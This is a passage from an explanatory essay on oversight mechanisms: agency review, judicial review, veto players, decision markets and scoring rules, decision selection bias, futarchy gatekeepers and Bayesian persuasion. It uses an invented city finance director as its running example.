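A rule that compels disclosure therefore achieves little, because the agency already has a reason to show whatever it can show easily. Only work that the overseer can't assess, or that takes a lot of effort to document, remains hidden. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson instead favour giving the overseer more expertise and making disclosure easier for the agency. They mention that the White House office that reviews US regulations had hired more staff with scientific training. If the city's finance director learned to read a flood model, the departments could spend their time on the model instead of the binder.

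The argument assumes that both sides want better plans. It doesn't cover a department that spends its hidden hours making a bad project look good, and so has an obvious reason to hide them.

### Leaving mistakes for a later stage

A rejection means wasted work for the agency in that model, but it can be a relief to other proposers because someone has stopped a mistake before it did any harm. Proposers who expect someone to catch their mistakes may take less care.

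Fox and Stephenson (2011), in *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing*, study a version of this problem. An elected leader faces an apparent crisis and can either continue with normal policy or do something drastic. Competent leaders know which is right. Incompetent leaders know only that normal policy is more likely to be right, and voters can't tell the two apart. Since only a competent leader would have good grounds for drastic action, taking it looks like a sign of competence. An incompetent leader who wants to be re-elected may therefore "posture" by proposing it without good grounds. A judge can then uphold the drastic policy or strike it down. (The model concerns recklessness more than laziness, but an analyst who skips a check because the director will catch any error is in a similar position.)

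In one of Fox and Stephenson's illustrations, normal policy is right 80% of the time and the judge's own assessment is right 65% of the time. Without a judge, an incompetent leader who postures instead of following normal policy ends up with the right policy only 20% of the time. With a judge who follows her own assessment, he ends up with it 65% of the time. With her, posturing lowers his chance of the right policy by 15 percentage points instead of 60. Fox and Stephenson call this the "bailout effect", and it encourages posturing.

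Voters also learn about the leader from the judge's ruling. With the same numbers, she strikes down 59% of the drastic proposals from incompetent leaders and 35% of those from competent ones, so a leader's reputation suffers when she rules against him. This "legitimation effect" can discourage posturing, and it may be larger or smaller than the bailout effect. If the ruling comes after the election, only the bailout effect remains, and review makes posturing more common. Ward and Gabel, in *Judicial Review Timing and Legislative Posturing*, also treat expected review as a source of moral hazard and extend the model to courts that can also rule after a policy has taken effect.

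The judge adapts to the leaders as well. In the illustration, she upholds every drastic proposal if incompetent leaders posture less than about 13% of the time, and strikes down every one if they posture more than about 71% of the time. She relies on her own assessment only between those two rates. Because she takes into account how limited her knowledge is, her review can make policy worse on average only by changing how the leaders behave.

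This complicates the case for expert reviewers. If the judge's assessments were right 75% of the time, the policy loss from posturing would fall further, to 5 percentage points, although voters would also learn more from her rulings. Fox and Stephenson find that a more competent judge can sometimes make judicial review less desirable. In the agency model, expertise lets the reviewer recognise good work she would otherwise miss, but in the judicial review model it also makes bad proposals safer to submit.

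A sympathetic reviewer can also reduce the effort put into a proposal. In *The Perils of Friendly Oversight* (Gerardi, Monzon and Grillo, 2021), a politician's effort determines how likely a reform is to be good. An expert authority reports on the reform to a legislature, which approves it only if it seems likely enough to be good. A friendly authority wants the reform to pass and sometimes reports that a bad one is good, while an unfriendly authority sometimes reports that a good one is bad. The politician has less reason to work under a friendly authority, because a bad reform is also likely to get a good report.

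For an invented example, let approval be worth 1 to the politician, and let the legislature approve any reform with at least a 20% chance of being good. If she wants a chance *e* of producing a good reform, the work costs her 0.525*e*² in an easy case and 0.75*e*² in a hard one. (The model also has equilibria in which she does no work and nothing passes. The table shows those with the most effort.)

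| Authority | Easy case: reform is good | Easy case: reform passes | Hard case: reform is good | Hard case: reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 17% | 85% | 16% | 80% |
| Truthful | 95% | 95% | 67% | 67% |
| Unfriendly | 94% | 92% | 50% | 38% |

In the easy case, the friendly authority makes the reform less likely to pass than the unfriendly one does, even though it is trying to help. Four out of five of the reforms that do pass are bad. In the hard case, friendliness helps the reform pass, because the politician would not work hard enough to satisfy an unfriendly authority. Gerardi and colleagues find that a friendly authority makes reform less likely when the legislature's standard is low and effort gets harder only slowly as the politician does more of it. A city whose fact-checkers like its building projects might therefore get careless plans, even if its finance director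 does not share their fondness.

### Experiments on double-checking

In the experiments on double-checking, any drop in effort comes mostly from the second checker, not the first. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search 320 simulated mammograms for a rare target, the letter E hidden in visual noise. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. Participants had to move a small sharpening tool over the images to see anything, so the software could record where they looked and for how long.

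In one experiment, two people inspected the same images in turn, and the second did not see what the first had marked. People who knew that a colleague would inspect the images after them searched as much of each image as people working alone, and for about as long. The second inspectors did not reduce their effort either. The teams found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for a single inspector, but they also raised more false alarms.

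In the other experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9 seconds and people working alone spent 7.6. Only the difference between the first and second inspectors was statistically reliable. Cymek suggests that the first inspectors may have worked harder than they would have alone, because they knew a colleague would see their marks and could judge their work.

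Earlier studies that Cymek reviews found similar results. In a simulated materials test, first inspectors who expected a second inspection found as many flaws as people working alone. When people checked a document that a highly reliable colleague had already checked, they spent less time on it and missed more errors. People who worked side by side also made less effort in one study of a simulated chemical plant, where two people monitoring the same automated system together checked no more of its decisions than one person did alone.

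These results make it less likely that people are less careful merely because someone will check their work. But the two mammogram experiments had only about 20 people in each group, enough to detect large differences but not small ones. The first inspectors also had nothing to gain from an uncaught error. In Fox and Stephenson's model, leaders posture because making the proposal improves their reputation, and experiments on finding letters in noise can't measure how common that is.

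### When a veto forces better proposals

Hirsch and Shotts (2023) show in *Veto Players and Policy Development* how a veto can make proposers work harder. In their model, each policy has a left-right position and a level of quality. Everyone values quality, but each person's payoff also falls by the square of the distance between the policy and their ideal position. A proposer on each side can put effort into developing a high-quality policy, and nobody can transfer that quality to a policy with a different position. A decision-maker in the centre picks a policy, and either of two veto players, one on each side, can block it and keep the status quo.

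In an invented example, the decision-maker's ideal position is 0, the proposers' ideals are −4 and 4, and the veto players' ideals are −2 and 2. Producing a unit of quality lowers its developer's utility by 4. The status quo is at −2 and has no quality. Because this is already the left-hand veto player's ideal position, he will accept a move of 1.5 to the right only if the new policy has at least 1.5² = 2.25 units of quality. The right-hand proposer dislikes the status quo enough to develop that much quality, so he proposes a policy at −0.5 with a quality of 2.25, which is worth 2 to the decision-maker.

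Without veto players, the two proposers would compete for the decision-maker's approval, and by the paper's formula she would get about 1.16 on average. If only the right-hand proposer could draft policies, she would get 0, because she could choose a policy with no quality at her own ideal position without his help, and he would only need to match that.

The same arrangement does much worse with other veto players or another status quo:

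| Veto players' ideals | Status quo | What the right-hand proposer develops | Worth to the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | −2 | a policy at −0.5 with quality 2.25 | 2 |
| −3 and 3 | −2 | a policy at −1.25 with quality 2.06 | 0.5 |
| −4 and 4 | −2 | nothing | −4 |
| −2 and 2 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The left-hand proposer develops nothing in any of these cases, because he is either close enough to the status quo already or unwilling to put in the effort the right-hand veto player would demand. As the veto players become more extreme, winning their consent takes more effort than the other proposer is willing to make as well. When the status quo is in the centre, neither proposer dislikes it enough to work on changing it. Very moderate veto players don't prevent new policies, but they reduce the competition between the proposers, and the decision-maker would again be better off without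 them.

In *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship*, an earlier version of the paper, Hirsch and Shotts (2015) state that a veto player is useful only if he opposes the proposer's change more than the decision-maker does. A veto player who shares the proposer's aims would accept anything the decision-maker would accept, so his veto wouldn't push the proposer to improve the proposal. Stronger opposition doesn't guarantee that he is useful, as the table shows.

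Hirsch and Shotts apply the model to the US Senate, where 41 of the 100 members can block most bills. They argue that senators in the centre may have kept this rule because it forces the majority to write better bills. They note that this argument is hard to test because policy quality is difficult to measure.

The proposers in Hirsch and Shotts's model respond to a veto with more work, while the leaders in Fox and Stephenson's may respond with less care. One reason is that a rejection leaves the right-hand proposer with only a status quo he dislikes, whereas a posturing leader has already impressed some voters and avoids a policy he expected to fail. Everyone in Hirsch and Shotts's model can also see a policy's quality. If the veto players could see only part of the work, as the overseer does in Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, some of the extra effort would probably go into the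 visible part. However much the proposer wants a change, there is a limit to the effort he will put into it.

### Lazy agencies and divergent agencies

More effort on a proposal is not always worthwhile. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson distinguish the complaint that agencies are lazy ("bureaucratic slack") from the complaint that they want the wrong things ("bureaucratic drift"). A strict overseer helps with laziness but generally not with divergent aims.

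Suppose the city's departments again have a cost of *x* + *y*, and value last year's budget at 1. If they are merely lazy, residents agree with them about the value of last year's budget, and the city loses only some of its officials' leisure to the extra effort. Residents then get a quality of 4 without a review and 5 with a director who demands 5. A director who demanded 6 would be even better, since the departments would be just willing to comply. One who demanded more than 6 would receive no plan and leave the city with last year's budget. The residents should therefore want a director who values last year's budget much more than they do, but not so much that the departments stop proposing.

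But a review can leave the residents worse off if the departments' aims diverge from theirs. Suppose the residents, like the director, value last year's budget at 5, and the departments' effort takes analysts away from other useful work. Without a review, the city gets a plan worth 4 but loses other work worth 2, for a net value of 2. With a director who demands 5, it gets a plan worth 5 but loses other work worth 3.25, for a net value of 1.75. If the departments propose nothing, it keeps last year's budget, worth 5. The review leads to the worst of the three outcomes because the director ignores the other work lost in meeting her demand. Her veto helps the residents only if she demands so much that the departments give up, and a ban on new plans would do the same.

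The residents' view of last year's budget may also lie between the departments' and the director's. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson show that whether the residents gain from a better plan still depends on what the departments would otherwise have done with the extra hours. If those hours would have been idle, the residents want the strictest director that the departments will tolerate. If they would have gone into something equally useful, such as inspecting bridges, making the departments work harder on the plan improves it but leaves the residents worse off.

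## Forecasts made when a human may reject the action

The departments care about the finance director's decision because they want to spend the money. The traders who forecast the plan's effects may have no opinion on the spending, but they also care about her decision, because their bets on the plan count only if she accepts it.

### Paying for forecasts about actions that nobody takes

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment rule under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting what he believes. Under the quadratic score, for example, a forecaster who reports a probability *r* that a plan will meet its target receives 1 − (1 − *r*)² if it does and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. If he believes the probability is 0.6, he expects to receive 0.76 if he reports 0.6. Any other report lowers his expected payment by the square of its distance from 0.6, so reporting 0.7 would lower it to 0.75.

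Markets can use the same idea. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a scheme by the economist Robin Hanson in which each trader replaces the previous forecast with a new one and earns the difference between the two scores. This avoids paying twice for the same information. With the quadratic score, a trader who correctly moves a forecast from 0.3 to 0.55 gains 0.25² = 0.0625 on average.

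A standard proper scoring rule works for elections or the weather, where the outcome becomes known whatever anyone predicted. But a city that chooses between two projects builds only one, so it never sees how the other would have turned out. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that the rule then no longer ensures that honest forecasts earn the best expected score.

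For example, suppose the city will build either a flood barrier or new drains, whichever has the higher forecast chance of preventing floods. The forecasts are 0.3 for the barrier and 0.6 for the drains. A trader agrees about the drains but knows that the barrier's chance is 0.55. If he reports this, the city still builds the drains and he earns nothing, because the bets on the barrier are void. If he also pushes the forecast for the drains down to 0.5, the city builds the barrier and he expects to gain 0.0625. He loses nothing by lying about the drains, because they aren't built and the bets on them are void.

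Wang and Pfeiffer set out the standard remedy, which is to choose at random, give every action some chance, and divide each score by the chance of the action chosen. Say the city builds the project with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. An honest trader will then see the barrier built only one time in twenty, but his score for it is multiplied by 20, so he still expects 0.0625. Lying about the drains now costs him 0.1² = 0.01 on average, because the city might build them. In general, for any set of actions,

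expected payment = sum of (chance of action × score / chance of action) = sum of scores

so the trader expects as much as if the city tried every action. He doesn't need to know the chances, but he has to trust that none of them is zero.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) point out in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that this remedy requires the city to sometimes choose the project it expects to be worse. If the city does so only 1% of the time, it makes fewer bad choices, but it has to multiply the scores in those cases by 100. This makes payments vary enormously and raises the most the city could lose.

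### When the chance of approval depends on the forecast

A final veto also makes it uncertain which action the city will take, but the uncertainty comes from a person who may react to the forecast. Suppose the finance director sees one forecaster's probability that the plan will meet its target. She always passes plans with a forecast of 0.7 or more, and passes half of the others. If she rejects the plan, the forecaster gets nothing. His expected payment is therefore

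P(pass | report) × expected score

Here are the options for a forecaster who believes 0.6:

| Report | Chance of passing | Expected score if it passes | Expected payment | Expected payment after dividing by the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Exaggerating lowers his accuracy score by 0.01 and doubles his chance of being paid. Even a forecaster who is certain the plan will fail does better by reporting 0.7, which earns him 0.51, than by reporting 0, which gives him a 50% chance of earning 1, or 0.5 on average. The director would never see a forecast below 0.7, so she would learn nothing by checking forecasts against her threshold.

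A forecaster who is charged for errors may instead want the plan rejected. Suppose the city charges him the square of his error and pays no bonus. If he believes the plan's chance of success is 0.72 and says so, the plan passes and he expects to lose 0.2016. If he reports 0.69, he expects to lose slightly more when the plan passes, 0.2025, but it passes only half the time, so his expected loss falls to about 0.101. He therefore understates the plan's chances to make a veto more likely. The two payment schemes differ only by a constant of 1, which wouldn't matter to a forecaster whose report couldn't affect the decision, but when a human can veto the plan, it determines whether he tries to get the plan approved or rejected.

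Traders who are rewarded for improving on the previous forecast usually want the human to approve the action, because they expect to gain from what they know. But they don't always exaggerate to get approval. If the previous forecast was 0.3, a trader who believes 0.6 expects to earn 0.045 by reporting honestly and 0.08 by reporting 0.7. If the previous forecast was 0.5, the same trader expects to earn 0.005 by reporting honestly and nothing by reporting 0.7, because his information is worth too little to make exaggerating worthwhile.

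Dividing the payment by the chance of passing restores the incentive to be honest, as the last column of the table shows. But this works only under conditions that a human veto may not meet. One is that whoever pays the forecasters must know the chance. This is easy when dice decide, but a director's chance of approving a plan has to be estimated accurately from her record. In the table's example, if she passes 49% of plans with low forecasts and the city divides by 50%, a forecaster already earns more by reporting 0.7 than by being honest.

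Approval and rejection must also each have some chance of happening. If the director never approves a plan with a forecast below 0.5, no multiplier can reward a forecaster for reporting 0.4. If she always approves plans with a forecast of 0.7 or more, nobody can test traders' forecasts about keeping last year's budget in those cases.

Finally, the veto must not depend on private information about the outcome. If the director visits the site and rejects plans in which she finds a problem, the plans she approves are better on average than the plans she received. Forecasters who know this will predict the results of the approved plans, because they are paid only for those. Dividing by her average approval rate doesn't help, because she is more likely to approve a good plan than a bad one.

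In their paper on proxies, Wang and Pfeiffer avoid these conditions by paying forecasters to predict something other than the plan's outcome. In the city, the director could commission an engineer's report and keep it sealed while forecasters predict whether it is favourable. She would then open it, pay them, and decide. Her decision doesn't affect their pay, so she can always choose what looks best.

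In the paper's simulations, a signal like this is favourable two-thirds of the time if the project will succeed and one-third of the time if it won't. A forecaster who gives the project a 0.6 chance of success would therefore predict a favourable signal with probability 0.53, and the director can work back from 0.53 to 0.6. The simulated forecasters and decision maker learned by trial and error, and the resulting decisions were about as good as those calculated from everyone's information.

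A director with no report of her own could offer one adviser a share of her gains and use his signal, or pay two advisers according to how well their signals agree. The second arrangement lets her pay them before the outcome is known, which is useful if it takes years to learn whether a barrier works. But in all versions the signals must be independent, apart from what they reveal about the project. If the forecasters know that the engineer favors concrete, they earn more by predicting his taste than by assessing the barrier, and the director may mistake their agreement for evidence about the barrier. Prendergast's yes-men had a similar reason to agree with their supervisor.

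### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

Some forecasters also have a stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so she has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

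Boutilier proposes paying her an ordinary proper score minus whatever she gains from the mayor's decision, so that she can't profit from changing it. He proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such a forecaster has this form.

Suppose the city's director will buy emergency pumps if a department gives a wet winter a probability of 0.7 or more. The department believes the probability is 0.6, and having the pumps is worth 0.2 to it on the scale of its quadratic score. If it honestly reports 0.6, its expected score is 0.76. If it reports 0.7, its expected score is 0.75, but the pumps bring its total to 0.95. If the city subtracts 0.2 from the department's score whenever it buys the pumps, that total falls to 0.75, and the department does better by reporting 0.6.

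The stake is hard to know. If the pumps are really worth 0.25 to the department, it gains 0.04 by lying. Boutilier shows that if the decision maker knows every stake to within a margin δ, a forecaster can gain at most 2δ from lying. The limit falls to δ if the decision maker consistently uses, for example, the lowest plausible figure.

The city can also pay more for accuracy. With a margin of 0.05, the department would lie whenever its belief was less than about 0.22 below the threshold. Multiplying the quadratic score by ten would shrink that range to about 0.07. Boutilier adds that lies near the threshold do limited damage, because the decision maker is almost indifferent there.

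The director could also keep her threshold secret. Boutilier finds that this reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it, because a forecaster who is fairly sure where the threshold is will still misreport near it. Secrecy is unnecessary if the director compensates forecasters properly. She only has to promise to subtract their stake in whatever decision she eventually makes.

Compensation may be expensive, because a forecaster who expects to get the decision she wants anyway may refuse to take part unless the payment is generous. Boutilier therefore recommends forecasters who share the decision maker's interests, have little at stake, or can be required to give a forecast. His model also assumes that the outcome is observed whatever the decision, as with rain. A forecast of the plan's own effects would also need the earlier remedies.

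### Why a correct forecast can mislead the reviewer

Even if every forecaster is honest and has no stake, the director's private information can cause *decision selection bias*, a gap between the outcome people expect given that someone takes an action and the outcome the action would cause. This bias arises when the decision uses information that the forecast lacks.

Suppose a proposal is worth either +10 or −10 to the city, with equal chance. The director approves every good proposal and rejects 80% of the bad ones. Out of 100 proposals, she approves 50 good ones and 10 bad ones, with a total value of 500 − 100 = 400. The correct forecast of a proposal's value, given that she approves it, is therefore 400/60 = 6.67, compared with an average of 0 across all the proposals she receives.

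A director who reads 6.67 as a reason to approve removes the check that the number assumed. If she approves everything, the average value of an approved proposal drops to 0. Traders who expect this will lower their forecast to 0, which gives her a reason to start checking again, and the forecast rises. The better she is at her job, the more misleading the number becomes: it would be 3.33 if she caught half of the bad proposals and 10 if she caught all of them. (How far reviewers really rely on forecasts is a separate question, which belongs with what human reviewers miss.)

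The bias can also make a useless project look valuable. Suppose the director approves a new sports hall only when unpublished figures show that tax receipts are strong. Unemployment will be 4% after a strong year and 6% after a weak one, with or without the hall. Traders correctly forecast 4% if she approves the hall and 6% if she rejects it, so the hall appears to cut unemployment by two points.

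Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* gives the example of a market on whether people are charming and good-looking. Dynomight is confident that prices would be higher for people who read the blog, but not because reading it improves their looks.

### Hanson and Dynomight

Hanson, who proposed decision markets in 1999, has discussed decision selection bias from the start. His slides *Conditional Markets* list it as a potential problem, alongside thin markets and incentives to bias the price. His blog post *Decision Selection Bias* describes a company whose board may dismiss its chief executive. The board will know exactly what the shares would be worth with and without him, while traders know only the range of possibilities. Based on what the traders know, the board should dismiss him, but their conditional prices favour keeping him. Hanson built the example as a worst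 case, and he argues from a range of other cases that the problem is rare.

His remedies are all meant to keep the decision from using information that the prices lack. The market can make the decision itself, or the decision-makers can trade and so reveal what they know. The time of the decision should also be clear. The organisers could measure prices over a short, announced period and pay more for information just before it, so that news comes out in time.

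*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that in 2025 Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into real markets. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organiser reveals which side coin B lands on 24 hours before the markets close, then flips the coin with the higher price. A contract on that coin pays $1 if it lands heads, and contracts on the other coin are cancelled.

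Traders rightly bid coin B far above coin A, even though everyone knew A was the better bet on the available information. If coin B turned out to be all tails, its price would collapse and traders would get their money back, so a contract on B would hardly ever lose. We calculate that it should have cost about 93 cents before the announcement, even if the wrong coin were flipped 10% of the time.

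This shows that early prices can mislead, but not that the market would have chosen badly, because everyone knew what coin B was by the time the markets closed. Flipping coin B only when it always lands heads, and coin A otherwise, gives heads 84% of the time. Dynomight accepts that the closing prices were sound, but offers a variant in which they aren't. In the variant, each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the markets close at once and a 1 in 30 chance that someone reveals what coin B is.

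In this variant, the markets are equally likely to close before or after the news arrives, so traders should pay about 74 cents for a contract on coin B. If the markets close first, the organiser flips B, although A is slightly better. The loss is only one percentage point here, but it could be much larger, since a trick coin with a 45% chance of heads would still trade above coin A, at about 62 cents.

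In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased in both versions. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides, and he advises avoiding that sequence. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser can hold a market just before each possible date, with three options: coin A, coin B, or wait.

Hanson and Dynomight therefore agree about the coins but disagree about how often real decisions resemble them. A decision with a final human veto resembles them whenever the reviewer learns something after the forecast, which is usually why there is a reviewer. To follow Hanson's advice, the director would have to finish her checks and publish the results before trading ends. If she announced that a proposal had passed, traders would still forecast 6.67, but she could then safely approve it based on that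 forecast because the checks would already be done.

Letting the market decide also works less well when traders have different information. Suppose traders expect the market to approve a costly city festival only in years when most of them foresee a boom. Approval is then a sign of a boom, so a trader should pay more for bets that depend on approval, even if the festival wastes money. Hanson's answer would be to get everyone's information into the price before the decision. The coin experiment doesn't test how well this works, because its organiser announced the crucial fact to everybody.

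### Deciding at random

Another remedy, which Hanson suggests in *Decision Selection Bias*, is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that a decision market would otherwise adopt. This does less harm than randomly adopting changes that the market would have rejected. He expects random rejection to give good forecasts of what happens without a change, but forecasts of what happens with the change could still be biased.

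A reader of the post objected that the bets would have to apply only to the random decisions, and the sports hall example shows why. If the city randomly rejects 5% of the halls that the director would have approved, then 100 proposals, half of them in strong years, lead to 50 rejections in weak years and an average of 2.5 in strong ones. The forecast for unemployment after a rejection falls only from 6% to 5.9%. If traders bet only on the random rejections, the forecast is 4%, the same as after an approval, and the director can see that the hall makes no difference to unemployment.

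Even then, in the example with proposals worth +10 or −10, random rejections show only what the city loses when it turns down proposals that she would have approved. To learn that the average proposal on her desk is worth 0, the city would have to approve some of the proposals that she wants to reject.

*No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* proposes choosing at random among the available actions in 0.1% of cases. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence of.) In the other 99.9%, the organiser cancels all bets and the decision maker is free to use the prices. Traders can win or lose only in the random cases, so they have a reason to forecast what each action would cause. The director would see a forecast of 0, to which she could add her own findings, instead of a forecast of 6.67 that already assumes them. But she would not get to make one decision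 in a thousand.

Some commenters on the post objected that few traders would research a question for a one-in-a-thousand chance of being paid. The author replied that someone willing to spend $10,000 on attracting traders could instead offer $10 million in the rare cases that count, and buy insurance to cover that payout for about $10,010. Others pointed out that traders' money would be tied up in bets that almost never count. One answer was to run 1,000 markets at once, settle one at random, and let traders use the same money in all of them.

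A more serious worry is manipulation by, for example, a builder who wants a contract and pushes up the forecast for his own bid, knowing that his bets will be cancelled 99.9% of the time. The author replies that other traders could then win a thousand times as much by betting against him, so his expected cost is no lower than in an ordinary market. This assumes that the other traders can raise enough money for such large bets, which nobody in the discussion shows.

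*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* reports two online experiments on markets of this general kind. Participants who had shown that they understood the market received some information and traded for eight rounds, first against an automated market maker only and then, in the second experiment, with one other trader as well. Random decisions are meant to make manipulation riskier, but where manipulation wasn't a real problem, choosing the action with the better forecast every time gave better decisions with less noise. A city with honest traders and no secrets would therefore lose by adding randomness. (Random checks also have other uses, which come up in the design of a veto layer.)

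### Does a decision market need a gatekeeper?

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on the Ethereum Research forum, argues that decision markets need human reviewers, even though a human veto can be a source of bias. It concerns organisations that issue a tradable token and adopt any proposal expected to raise the token's price. Traders can buy or sell the token on condition that the proposal passes, or on condition that it fails. In the post's examples, a proposal passes if the token's price conditional on passing is at least 2% above its price conditional on failing.

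Some proposals pass only because of selection bias. One invented example in the post is a $600,000 advertising campaign that has a 20% chance of being worth $1.2 million, if a major exchange joins in, and is otherwise worth $100,000. On average, it loses $280,000. But if the news arrives while the market is open, the campaign will tend to pass when the exchange has joined, so traders should value the token more highly on condition that the campaign passes. A proposer could therefore add uncertainty on purpose. According to the post, though, the effect limits itself, because a higher price also lets some bad versions through.

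Others pass because the proposer pushes up the price by buying tokens. Say he wants $1 million for consulting that the organisation doesn't need, and traders think the token will be worth $0.98 if he gets it and $1.00 if he doesn't. To hold the first price at $1.02, he has to buy from everyone who wants to sell, overpaying by $0.04 per token. If holders sell him 10 million tokens, he loses $400,000 on them to gain $1 million. If the proposal fails, his purchases are cancelled and he loses only the cost of submitting it. Many holders won't sell to him even if they dislike the proposal, because they would be giving up their tokens if it passed.

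Proposers can use the same method to avoid work. Someone who asks for $300,000 to do a job that costs him $180,000 can keep the price up by buying tokens, without intending to deliver. If few traders sell, he takes the loss on the tokens he bought and skips the job. If so many sell that this loss would exceed $180,000, he does the job, which makes the tokens worth what he paid.

Vague proposals also discourage traders from betting against them. In another of the post's examples, a trader thinks there is a 60% chance that a secretive proposal is bad. Betting against it would earn him $26,000 if it is bad, but lose him $60,000 if it is a good proposal with hidden details. On average he would lose $8,400, so he doesn't bet, even though he thinks the proposal is probably bad.

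A proposer may threaten the organisation. For example, a firm that supplies trading liquidity asks for a $500,000 grant that is worth only $100,000 to the organisation, and says it will leave if it doesn't get it. The threat lowers the token's predicted price if the proposal fails, so the proposal passes. The prices are accurate, and the organisation is better off paying this time, although it would do better if everyone knew that it never paid.

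Some of these problems have partial solutions within the market, such as letting people who own no tokens bet against proposals, or settling some cases at random. For the rest, the post relies on reviewers who reject vague proposals, threats and contracts that leave delivery optional. But these reviewers could let their own harmful proposals through and block any proposal to stop them. The author knows of no defence against all five problems that avoids this risk.

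Most of this gatekeeping takes place before trading starts, so it harms forecasts less than a final veto would. Traders already know that the reviewers have admitted the proposal, so they don't have to guess what an approval will reveal about it. A final veto could block the same proposals, but traders who trusted it would expect it to stop the bad ones, and so would pay more for tokens that depend on approval. The price would again reflect a check that hasn't happened yet.

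One reader replied that the danger was more theoretical than practical. He argued that if an organisation lets someone take 2% of its value, people will expect others to try the same, and the token will lose far more than 2%. He cited a request that Kleros, a blockchain arbitration project, pay an inflated salary to a developer it didn't need. The direct cost might be 1% or 2%, but he would value the token 5% to 10% lower if the request passed.

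The author asked why one bad approval should make the next more likely, since every proposal faces the same test. The reader answered that an approval would be evidence that the organisation is easy to exploit, and might also encourage imitators. The author agreed that this could protect the organisation, but pointed out that the first effect is a form of decision selection bias. Random settlement would weaken the protection, while keeping the bias would leave the organisation exposed to proposals like the advertising campaign. A holder who values his tokens well above the market price may also keep them even after marking them down by 10%. The exchange included no market data on the size of the discount, so the argument for a gatekeeper still relies on invented examples, and the argument against it relies on one trader's account of what he would do.

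## Arguments and evidence chosen to reach the approval threshold

A proposer who can't influence a market can still choose the evidence that the reviewer sees. The city's departments commission the flood study that the finance director reads before she decides, and they can design it to make her approval more likely. This can work even if the study is truthful and she knows exactly why they designed it that way.

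### A truthful test that helps only the proposer

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Three defendants in ten are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, but must legally report the full result.

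The same numbers can describe a review. Suppose 30% of proposals are good, and the director approves any proposal that she thinks has at least a 50% chance of being good. Without a test, she rejects them all. With a perfect test, she approves the good 30%. The departments do best with a test that passes every good proposal and three in seven of the bad ones. For every 100 proposals:

| | Pass the test | Fail the test |
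|---|---|---|
| Good proposals | 30 | 0 |
| Bad proposals | 30 | 40 |

The director approves the 60 that pass, and half of them are bad. She reasons correctly, since she knows that a proposal that passes has a 50% chance of being good. Her decisions are right in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had rejected everything. The test has raised approvals from 0 to 60 without making her decisions more accurate.

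Her beliefs after the test must average out to the original 30%, and they do, because 60% of the time her belief is 50% and 40% of the time it is zero. The departments can design the test to produce any spread of beliefs with that average. They lose nothing when a test fails, because she would have rejected the proposal without it. They therefore design the test so that a failure lowers her belief to zero and a pass raises it just enough for her to approve. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both features hold much more generally.

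If a share *g* of proposals is good and the director approves at a belief of *t*, the departments can get a share *g*/*t* approved, as long as *g* is below *t*. With *g* at 30%:

| Belief she requires | Bad proposals that pass the test | Proposals she approves | Approved proposals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 29% | 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 11% | 37.5% | 80% |
| 100% | 0% | 30% | 100% |

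A director should require a 50% chance that a proposal is good if a bad one does as much harm as a good one does good, and an 80% chance if a bad one does four times as much harm. Either way, the test the departments choose leaves her no better off than rejecting everything. But if approving a bad proposal and rejecting a good one are equally harmful, and she could commit to requiring 80%, the departments would run the stricter test and she would be right in 92.5% of cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a reviewer who could commit to rejecting anything uncertain would get full disclosure. As in the earlier models, though, such a promise would be hard to keep.

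A larger share of good proposals can also lead the departments to provide less evidence. If more than half of the proposals were good, she would approve them all without a test, so the departments would have no reason to offer one.

A partly informative test helps here because the director can only say yes or no. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a politician who can choose any policy on a scale, and a lobbyist who commissions a study to influence her. The lobbyist's preferred policy depends partly on the facts and partly on a fixed aim. He does best with a study that reveals everything if the facts carry more than half the weight, and with no study if they carry less than half.

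### One source, a fixed test and a known threshold

The 60% figure assumes that the departments are the director's only source of evidence, that they commit to a test before they know the result, and that they know what she requires.

Commitment is realistic where a rule enforces it. Major medical journals, for example, consider only clinical trials that researchers registered before enrolling patients. The departments could withhold some results without changing the outcome, as long as the director knows which test they ran and can verify the results they report. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the departments can gain no more without commitment than with it, so 60% is an upper limit if the director reasons correctly.

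Now suppose she has her own quick check, which is right for 80% of good proposals and 80% of bad ones. If the departments keep their old test, she approves only 24 good proposals and 6 bad ones, and is right in 88 of 100 cases.

But if they expect her check, they can redesign the test. Their best design strongly endorses one proposal in six. Of these, 80% are good, and she approves them even if her own check is unfavourable. Of the remaining proposals, 20% are good, and she approves each one only if her check is favourable. In total, she approves about 43 proposals, of which about 17 are bad.

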